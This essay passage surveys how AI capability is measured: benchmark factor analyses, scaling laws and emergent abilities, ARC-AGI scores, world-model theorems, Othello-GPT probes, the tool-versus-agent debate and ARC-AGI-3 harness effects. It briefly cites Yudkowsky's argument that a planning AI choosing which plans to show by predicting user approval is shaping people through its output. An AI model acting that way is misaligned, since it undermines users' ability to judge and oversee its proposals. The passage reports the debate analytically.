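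Kearns's own results don't support so strong a conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as when he included size. So the curve broke up the dominant factor. In a separate check, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests only from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns's prediction experiment supports the same conclusion. He left out one set of questions at a time and used the other 18 to predict how the best models would do on it. The average error was 3.56 when he predicted from size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his structured model. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, but both did far better than size alone. A model's results on other tests therefore contain information about how it will do on a new one that its parameter count doesn't.

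### One ability or many investments

If parameter counts don't fully explain why scores rise together, something else must contribute. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

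Benchmark scores look much the same whether abilities rise together for a deep reason or a contingent one, but the reason affects what a single exam result shows about a model's other abilities. If the reason is deep, a model that improves at mathematics has probably also improved at tasks its developer never thought about, whereas if it is contingent, the model has improved at other tasks only if somebody paid for that improvement.

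Epoch AI's analysis offers a little evidence for the contingent world. The first component captured about half of the variance. A small second component was of borderline statistical significance, and models scored high on it if they were good at operating software and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had focused on programming and office-type tasks, and the gains apparently didn't carry over to advanced mathematics to the same extent. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* links its second dimension to task-specific training, which also fits the contingent world.

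A better test would be a new benchmark using a task so unusual that no developer had prepared for it. If the models ranked in the same order on it as on other benchmarks, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

Correlations between benchmarks are a guide only to models built in the usual way. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. So it is reasonable to expect an ordinary new model with a high mathematics score to program well too. But it may not if its developer trained it heavily on mathematics problems and little else.

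### Scaling laws and sudden jumps

The case for scale began around 2020, when researchers found that a model's error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as they increased parameters, data and computation together. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same proportion. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, that proportion is about 11%, so improvement is predictable but requires large increases in computation.

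The scaling hypothesis is that continuing to enlarge the same basic kind of system will eventually produce general intelligence. The scaling laws don't establish this, because they describe how well systems predict text. Someone still has to show that better prediction brings other abilities, and which ones.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were "emergent", meaning that small models lacked them and large models had them, with no gradual improvement to predict them from. Kearns gives modular arithmetic, or finding remainders, as one example. Small models failed at it, and accuracy began to climb suddenly once training passed about 10^22 arithmetic operations. This worried people concerned with safety, since a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

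Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is an independent chance, the scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
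| 99% | 90% |

A model that goes from 50% to 80% accuracy on each digit has improved a lot, but its score on whole answers barely rises. The next improvement, from 80% to 99%, is smaller but raises that score enough to look like a breakthrough. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a model gets no credit on a question until it ranks the right option above all the wrong ones.

This explains many jumps well, but the jumps still matter. A bank can't use an account number with even one wrong digit, so an all-or-nothing score is right for the bank's purposes, and usefulness does arrive suddenly. The reply gives researchers reason to hope that they could have seen the jumps coming with a finer measure.

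The dispute is now largely about how reliable such warnings are. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the benchmark scores of weaker models could predict how stronger ones would do on some of the supposedly emergent tasks. Kearns's experiment also tested this kind of prediction, by using the weakest 80% of models to predict the strongest 20%. The predictions were fairly good for most tasks and bad for a few. On questions about the order of events in a person's day, the error was about five times the average for the structured model and seven times the average for size alone. So jumps are more predictable than they seemed in 2022, but forecasters can still miss one.

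### What design and training add

In Kearns's data, parameter count explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Models of equal size can therefore score very differently, and much of the difference must come from how developers designed and trained them.

Developers usually have to build another component to give a pipeline like Watson's a new ability. A language model is a single network that learns from all its training text at once. As developers enlarged these networks, the networks overtook specialised programs at translation, summarising and other language tasks without a separate design for each. This is the best evidence for Epoch AI's deep world.

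However, a change in design made the current scale of language models possible, so design and scale aren't really rival explanations. Nearly all language models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. It lets computers process many parts of a text in parallel during training, which made very large models practical. According to figures that Kearns takes from Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest training runs grew tenfold every five years before 2017 and tenfold about every 14 months afterwards.

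Later training can also raise one ability while lowering another. In Burnell and colleagues' 2023 data, models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). If only scale mattered, the two abilities would have risen or fallen together.

The biggest recent change is reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which models practise writing out their steps at length on problems with checkable answers. These models also do far more computation on each question when people use them. The extra computation helps most when the result can be checked. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 97%, but this helps only if something can pick out the right one.

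### What preceded the gains on ARC-AGI

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles Chollet published in 2019, are a useful record of these changes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The early figures in this table come from ARC Prize's announcements at the time.

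| Date | System | What had changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | | ARC-AGI-1: 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Much more pretraining | ARC-AGI-1: 5% |
| December 2024 | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, long computation | ARC-AGI-1: 76%, or 88% with about 170 times the computation |
| March 2025 | Best reasoning models | Harder puzzles | ARC-AGI-2: under 10% |
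| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Newer model | ARC-AGI-2: 31% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | Repeated attempts and checks | ARC-AGI-2: 54% |

Scores on the ARC puzzles rose five points over four years of larger models, then about 70 more with o3, a new kind of model. This is strong evidence that pretraining alone was a slow way to gain this skill. It is weaker evidence about which change caused the larger gain, because o3 differed from GPT-4o in several ways, and OpenAI had also trained it on many of the public ARC puzzles.

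The comparisons that change only one thing are more informative. Giving the same version of o3 far more computation added 12 points. The last two rows also share an underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro. Software from a company called Poetiq has the model propose a solution, check it and revise it, which ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop. This added 23 points but raised the cost of each puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The method suits ARC puzzles because a rule that fails on the example grids must be wrong. Many ordinary tasks, like advising a friend, come with no examples to check against.

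Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may also come from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize gives models the grids as plain numbers and doesn't mention colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, still referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colours. This suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. Keeping the official test puzzles private gives limited protection if they closely resemble the public ones. Newer models have scored well above all of these results, and the same doubt applies to them.

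ARC Prize also gave awards to some very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3, and repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains from scratch on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set.

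These networks show that a clever design can replace an enormous amount of scale on one kind of problem. They also show how little a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 says about breadth, since neither network can hold a conversation or answer a history question. (Passing 90% may be another matter, as no network this small had come close.)

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks the design of language models is wrong, so neither scale nor reasoning training will make them generally intelligent.

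One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as a language model writes. Once the model has written a token (a word or part of a word), it can't change it. If each token has some small chance e of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have through text, and argues that children learn from this visual data that unsupported objects fall. He thinks an intelligent system should plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them, which next-word prediction doesn't require. In a 2022 paper he proposed a system with separate modules for perception, prediction, goals and action.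 Its predictor would forecast an abstract summary of what happens next and leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

The argument about errors has fared worst. ARC Prize describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Deep Think solved after writing 138,000 tokens of reasoning. If each token had carried a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, the chance of success would have been about one in a million. The formula assumes that mistakes are permanent, but reasoning models often go back and correct them. ARC Prize quotes one that writes "Wait" and reconsiders a row of the grid. LeCun could fairly answer that this is wasteful, since the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro solved the same puzzle with 96 tokens.

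His point about planning has held up better. The large gains on ARC-AGI came when developers added search, checking and feedback to next-word prediction, and these features are close to what he said was missing. But developers added them to the same kind of network, without the separate modules he recommended. This counts against his claim that language models are a dead end, unless "language model" means only a system that just predicts text.

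The comparison with children is harder to assess. People blind from birth take in almost none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet they grow up with normal intelligence, so a huge stream of images can't be essential. But they do have touch, hearing and a body that acts on things, all of which a model trained on text lacks. ARC Prize partly agrees with LeCun about the result, saying that a model's reasoning still depends on how well its training covered the subject, which is much less true of people. High scores in mathematics or programming can't rule out this objection, because people have written about those subjects at enormous length.

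## Does answering questions well require a model of the world?

LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict how its surroundings change. It is hard to tell from a system's answers whether it has one, because there are other ways to get the same answers. Suppose three programs give directions in a town with a river and two bridges:

- The list program stores associations. It has a list of past questions and the routes that worked.
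- The rules program uses local rules of thumb, such as "to cross the river, go to the old bridge".
- The map program works out each route from a map.

If people ask only common questions, all three programs may score 100%. If someone asks about a pair of places that isn't on the list, the list program can only offer the route for a similar pair, while the rules will usually still work. Suppose the old bridge closes and someone tells all three programs. The list program keeps sending people to the bridge, and so does the rules program unless it has a rule for closures. The map program deletes one line from its map, which changes every route that used the bridge and no others.

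A good sign of a world model is that one new fact changes all the answers that depend on it and no others. The line between having a world model and not having one isn't sharp, since a program with thousands of rules, including some about closures, could behave much like one with a map. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model.

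### A theorem about capable agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because an agent can keep observing the world directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents competent at many long tasks must have such a model.

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see the current state. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For example, when a robot in a house pushes a door that sticks, the door might open 70% of the time. They define a world model as an approximate list of all such probabilities, which is enough to simulate the house.

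A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Some goals let the agent choose between sequences, as when a maintenance robot can either fix a machine or fetch an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 50% and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

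To recover the 70% from the robot's behaviour, we can offer it a choice of two bets. The robot first presses button A or button B, then pushes the door ten times. It wins with A if the door opens at most k times, and with B if the door opens more than k times. Its first action therefore reveals which bet it prefers.

When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a perfect agent presses B. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses A. The procedure subtracts a half from the k at which the agent switches and divides the result by the number of pushes, which gives 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. If we repeat this for every state, action and outcome, we recover the whole model without looking inside the agent.

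A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. In general, if the true probability is p, the error is at most:

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives this limit for the sticking door. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push adds two sub-goals (pushing the door and getting the required result) and pressing the button adds one.

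| Goal depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it keeps up that rate on very deep goals. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, the limit on the model's error for a perfect agent at depth 201 would be about three times the event's probability, so the agent might not need to represent the event at all.

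Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155, because testing deeper goals can't reveal knowledge the agents don't have. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked fairly well. Because the researchers built these agents with an explicit world model, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that agents built without one acquire it.

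### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues have a companion result about agents that are good only at immediate goals. Suppose the robot's only aim is to open the door with one action, and it can push or kick. If pushing works 70.1% of the time and kicking 70.0%, the best robot always pushes. It would also always push if the figures were 5.1% and 5.0%, so its choice shows which action works better but not how well either one works.

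They prove that even if an agent is perfect at one-step goals, its choices put no limit on the probabilities. Their proof relies on the possibility that all actions have exactly the same effects, so that any choice is as good as any other. Such exact ties are rare, but even without one, as with pushing and kicking, we can learn almost nothing from the robot's choice about how often the door opens.

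Most exam questions are one-step tasks in this sense, because nothing carries over from one answer to the next question. To answer a question with four options correctly, a system only has to rank the right option above the others, and it can do that using associations or rules of thumb. So even a perfect score needn't depend on a world model.

Answering questions well may still require a model of the world. The recovery procedure uses only the robot's first action, so each bet amounts to a two-option question, such as whether a door pushed ten times by the robot is more likely to open at most seven times or more than seven. A system without a body that answered all such questions correctly would reveal the same probabilities as the robot. This fits Gardner and colleagues' view that question answering is only a format. Whether it requires a world model depends on whether the questions systematically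 cover the results of long series of actions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's policy, the rule that determines its action for each situation and goal, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A giant table with the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. Like Block's conversation machine, the table would contain a lot of information but wouldn't use it to make predictions.

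A table covering every goal would be impossibly large, but the proof requires competence at only about n goals for each probability, and a system could memorise the right bets for those. So the theorem doesn't rule out stored associations. The conference version was titled *General agents need world models*. The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what the theorem establishes.

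Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the standard of competence. They prove that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will fail to meet the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small failures can add up over many steps, as LeCun argued about tokens.

This limits how far the theorem applies to real agents, but doesn't contradict it, since the theorem sets a maximum depth. An agent may succeed at shopping online because it can log in and submit the order form, even if it is wrong about much of the rest of the website. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Their algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's model only where someone already knows that probability.

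The original theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Random choice makes the proof harder because a robot could choose between the bets by tossing a coin. It would win half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best possible result, but its choices would reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5.

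This version holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve them by moving at random, without knowing it. It only has to judge which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need the true probabilities. The theorem might also be false if there were a penalty for slowness. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* shows that a perfect agent must encode a model of what it will observe if the environment resets between attempts.

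All these results concern agents with a wide range of goals. *Jeopardy!* and chess are closer to a single goal, and an agent that is perfect at one goal may encode much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn about it from seeing the best policy for one ordinary reward. The amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, which specify only the best action in each state. A complete model of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an informal account of the work, says that even this result is far from showing that the information inside the agent is a world model.

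### Looking inside a network that plays Othello

The most direct evidence comes from looking inside networks, and much of it involves Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They never gave it the board or the rules, and it only had to continue each list with a legal move.

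Othello-GPT's moves were almost always legal. When the researchers removed all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the model still did well on those games. So it can't have relied only on memorised games.

To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a game. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from these activations what was on each square. A probe that works on new games shows that the activations contain this information. But a powerful probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it already represented in the activations, and the network might never use the information the probe finds.

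Li and colleagues found that complex probes could read the board much better than linear ones, which only compute weighted sums. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues later found the reason, which is that the network labels discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Since the players alternate, the same signal means black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes worked well when the researchers used them to look for "mine" and "yours" instead.

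Researchers test whether the network uses the information by editing the activations so that, according to the probe, one disc has changed colour. They then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the edited board. In Li's experiments, the average number of errors fell from about 2.6 without the edit to about 0.1 with it. The edits worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for them.

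However, Li and colleagues repeated the edit at several layers of the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that the layers gradually build up a representation of the board, and notes that editing a single layer also had some effect.

This is strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. It resembles what happens when the map program deletes a bridge. But researchers still disagree about what kind of representation it is. In 2024 a team including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that Othello-GPT works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain square and the next two squares are occupied, certain discs flip.

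I don't think this contradicts Li's result, because a network can use rules of thumb to build a board and then use that board to choose its moves. But it suggests that the network may fail in positions its rules of thumb don't cover, whereas a program with the rules of Othello wouldn't.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, argue that linear probes mainly find features useful for classification, and prefer a method that breaks activations into features without using labels. Richens and colleagues add that when researchers train a probe on labelled boards, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. Intervention reduces this worry because it tests whether the network's own moves change.

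How often a model chooses legal moves is a weaker guide. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a single-layer model chose legal moves about 95% of the time, compared with over 99% for larger models. If errors were independent, a model that is right 95% of the time would finish about 5% of 60-move games without an illegal move, compared with about 55% for a model that is right 99% of the time.

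### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict its data accurately without learning the law that produced it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planets' paths in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their next positions accurately. All the orbits obeyed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

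The researchers used a method called the inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned anything like this law. They train the network briefly on a few examples, which many different rules could fit, and see how it extends them. If it extends them in line with Newton's law, that suggests it had already learned something like the law. Otherwise, it was probably relying on something else.

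To extract a force law, they trained the network further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets. Then they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula, to fit the forces the network predicted. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned many local patterns without the single law behind them.

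A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose we predict the Earth's position tomorrow by assuming that it will move as far, and in the same direction, as it did since yesterday. The error is only about 0.03% of the distance to the Sun, although the rule doesn't mention the Sun or gravity. But if the Earth kept going in a straight line for three months, the predicted position would be further from the real one than the Earth is from the Sun. (The network wasn't necessarily using this rule. It is just the simplest example of a good one-step prediction that needs no force law.)

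Arguably, the network had no reason to learn about forces, because it only had to predict positions. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them, and Kepler's laws are a good model for predicting where a planet will be. So the experiment doesn't rule out that the network had some world model, but it does show that accurate predictions about orbits are poor evidence that a network has learned the law that would also apply to a falling apple or a spacecraft.

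Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had apparently kept the information needed to continue the game and lost some of the rest. This is compatible with Li's interventions, because a representation can affect every move and still be incomplete.

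### When a task needs a world model

A system doesn't need a world model to answer a fixed set of questions that is small enough to memorise, or to make choices that depend only on which option is best right now. But a model can save a lot of memory. A town with 1,000 places has 499,500 pairs of places, and the list program has to store a route for each pair, while the map program stores each street only once. This is a reason to expect training to produce world models in some systems that only answer questions, and Othello-GPT suggests that this can happen. But rules of thumb also save memory, so we can't assume that a system too small to store a list of answers has a map.

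An agent needs a world model when it has to succeed reliably at many different goals that each take many steps. A single performance, however difficult, doesn't meet this condition because it shows success at only one goal. Even when an agent does meet the condition, the proofs establish only that its policy contains the information in a world model, and only in simple environments.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a lamp and a heater in the robot's house always come on together. The robot could achieve every goal in the house without knowing whether the lamp turns on the heater or the heater turns on the lamp. But if someone unplugs the lamp, the robot needs to know which causes which to predict whether the heater will still work.

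An examiner could test for some of this with written questions. The exam could describe one unfamiliar system, ask 50 questions about it, then change a single fact and ask the same 50 again. A candidate with a good model would change the answers that depend on that fact and keep the others. A candidate using rules of thumb might still pass one such test, but would be less likely to pass many tests with different systems and different changes.

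Astra's high score on FrontierMath is hardly evidence for or against a model of the world, because the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how anything in the world changes. The symbolic notes Astra wrote about unfamiliar games are more relevant, because Astra had to act on them.

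## Does a system that answers well also act well?

ARC Prize tells a language model in a few sentences that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with the exact action it wants to take. The harness sends the model the current state of the board as text, carries out the last action in the model's reply, and sends back the new board. This repeats until the game ends.

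An agent that does office work uses the same loop. If a user asks the agent to move a meeting, the model might first reply that the calendar should be opened. The harness opens it and returns its contents, the model picks a free slot, the harness fills it in, and so on. In effect, the harness repeatedly prompts the model with the question "What should be done next?"

A model that can name the best next move in a chat window can also supply the moves for an agent, without any change to its parameters. But the agent is the model and the harness together, and it may act badly even if the model answers most questions well.

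### Would answering systems stay tools?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent also carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it finds a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky noted that Watson acted as an agent on *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have been a tool and displayed its top answers with their confidence scores. He thought that people could build even extremely capable AI as tools, and that this would be much safer.

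Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the shortest route is easy to define and that a driver can check it on the map. But a program that plans how to cure a disease has to search a vast number of plans, then choose which ones to show and which of their consequences to mention. People can't easily check a plan they could never have devised. If the program chooses plans by predicting which ones its user will approve of, it is already selecting its output for its effect on a person.

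The writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents anyway in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The first is that having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so competition favours systems that don't need approval. The second is that agents should become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use computation.

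K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed about what form the automation would take. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that developers could automate almost any task, including AI research, with a collection of services that each do a bounded job. They wouldn't need to build a single agent with broad, lasting goals.

Branwen's economic argument has held up best. OpenAI advertises Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records and installing software, and reports giving it "targeted training for professional environments". Karnofsky was right that a system could know a great deal and do nothing but answer questions, as the first chatbots did. However, turning such a tool into an agent turned out to take a fairly simple piece of software that anyone can write.

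Drexler's prediction has been moderately accurate. Companies mostly give agents bounded jobs, as he expected, but one general model now does work that he thought would be split among many services. Yudkowsky's argument was about systems that plan far better than people, so current systems barely test it.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. On an exam with 20 separate questions, it will average 19 marks. But if a task has 20 steps and each depends on the one before, the system finishes only if it gets all of them right:

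0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

It completes the task about 36% of the time. With 100 steps, it would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter more for an agent than exam scores suggest. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. The gain on an exam would be only 4.5 points, but the system can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

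Like LeCun's argument about tokens, this calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the system notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 90%. So an agent that repairs most of its mistakes can outperform one that makes fewer but never checks for them.

Acting can be easier than answering. A programmer in an exam has to write code that works first time, while an agent can run the code, read the error message and try again. Trying again doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

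### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games that test whether a system can learn from its own actions. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and required only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals. They rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy first level, which luck can sometimes beat. To check that two games were really different, they looked at whether a single program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both.

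ARC Prize lists four abilities that the games are meant to test:

- exploration, or acting in order to get information
- modelling, or turning observations into rules that predict what will happen
- goal-setting, or working out which future states to aim for
- planning and execution, including changing the plan when something unexpected happens

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

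The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each completed level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking doesn't affect the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. Credit for beating people is capped, and ARC Prize stops a run when it reaches five times the typical human number of actions.

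A model that completed every level but took five times as many actions as people would therefore score only about 4%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, this means the scores can't be compared with those from earlier ARC tests, which only counted correct solutions.

Even so, the first results were very poor. At launch in March 2026, models were measured against the second-best of ten human players, and the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize then switched to an easier standard, close to the median performance of the people who completed each level, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50%. A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%.

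By then leading models were already doing well on expert questions, but a model could be much better at answering than at acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly later model, scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's original set-up.

### Winning a level for the wrong reason

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

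The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 identified within six moves which key turned the container and which one dipped it, but never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks. It then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

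In a third kind of failure, a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter there, but the second level required the player to push shapes into matching places. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets, so its success on the first level was poor evidence of how it would do on the second.

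The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on a wrong theory and acted on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. In a game based on reflection, it named the mirror effect and then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. (GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize studied its behaviour in separate ones.)

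### What the harness forgot

OpenAI's researchers suspected that some of these failures came from the harness. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

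Changing two settings raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth. The first setting, retained reasoning, kept the model's earlier reasoning available. The second, compaction, summarised the earlier part of a long record instead of deleting it.

This is good evidence of the harness's effect, because the model and the games were the same both times. It also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5, which may have kept reopening questions partly because it couldn't see how it had settled them. Even with better memory, though, Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

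Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

A harness can raise a model's score by supplying a strategy for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game, where the strategy didn't transfer, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an extreme case, a "Human Intelligence Harness" into which people put as much of their own knowledge as they could. It scores 95.3% on the public games.

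### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

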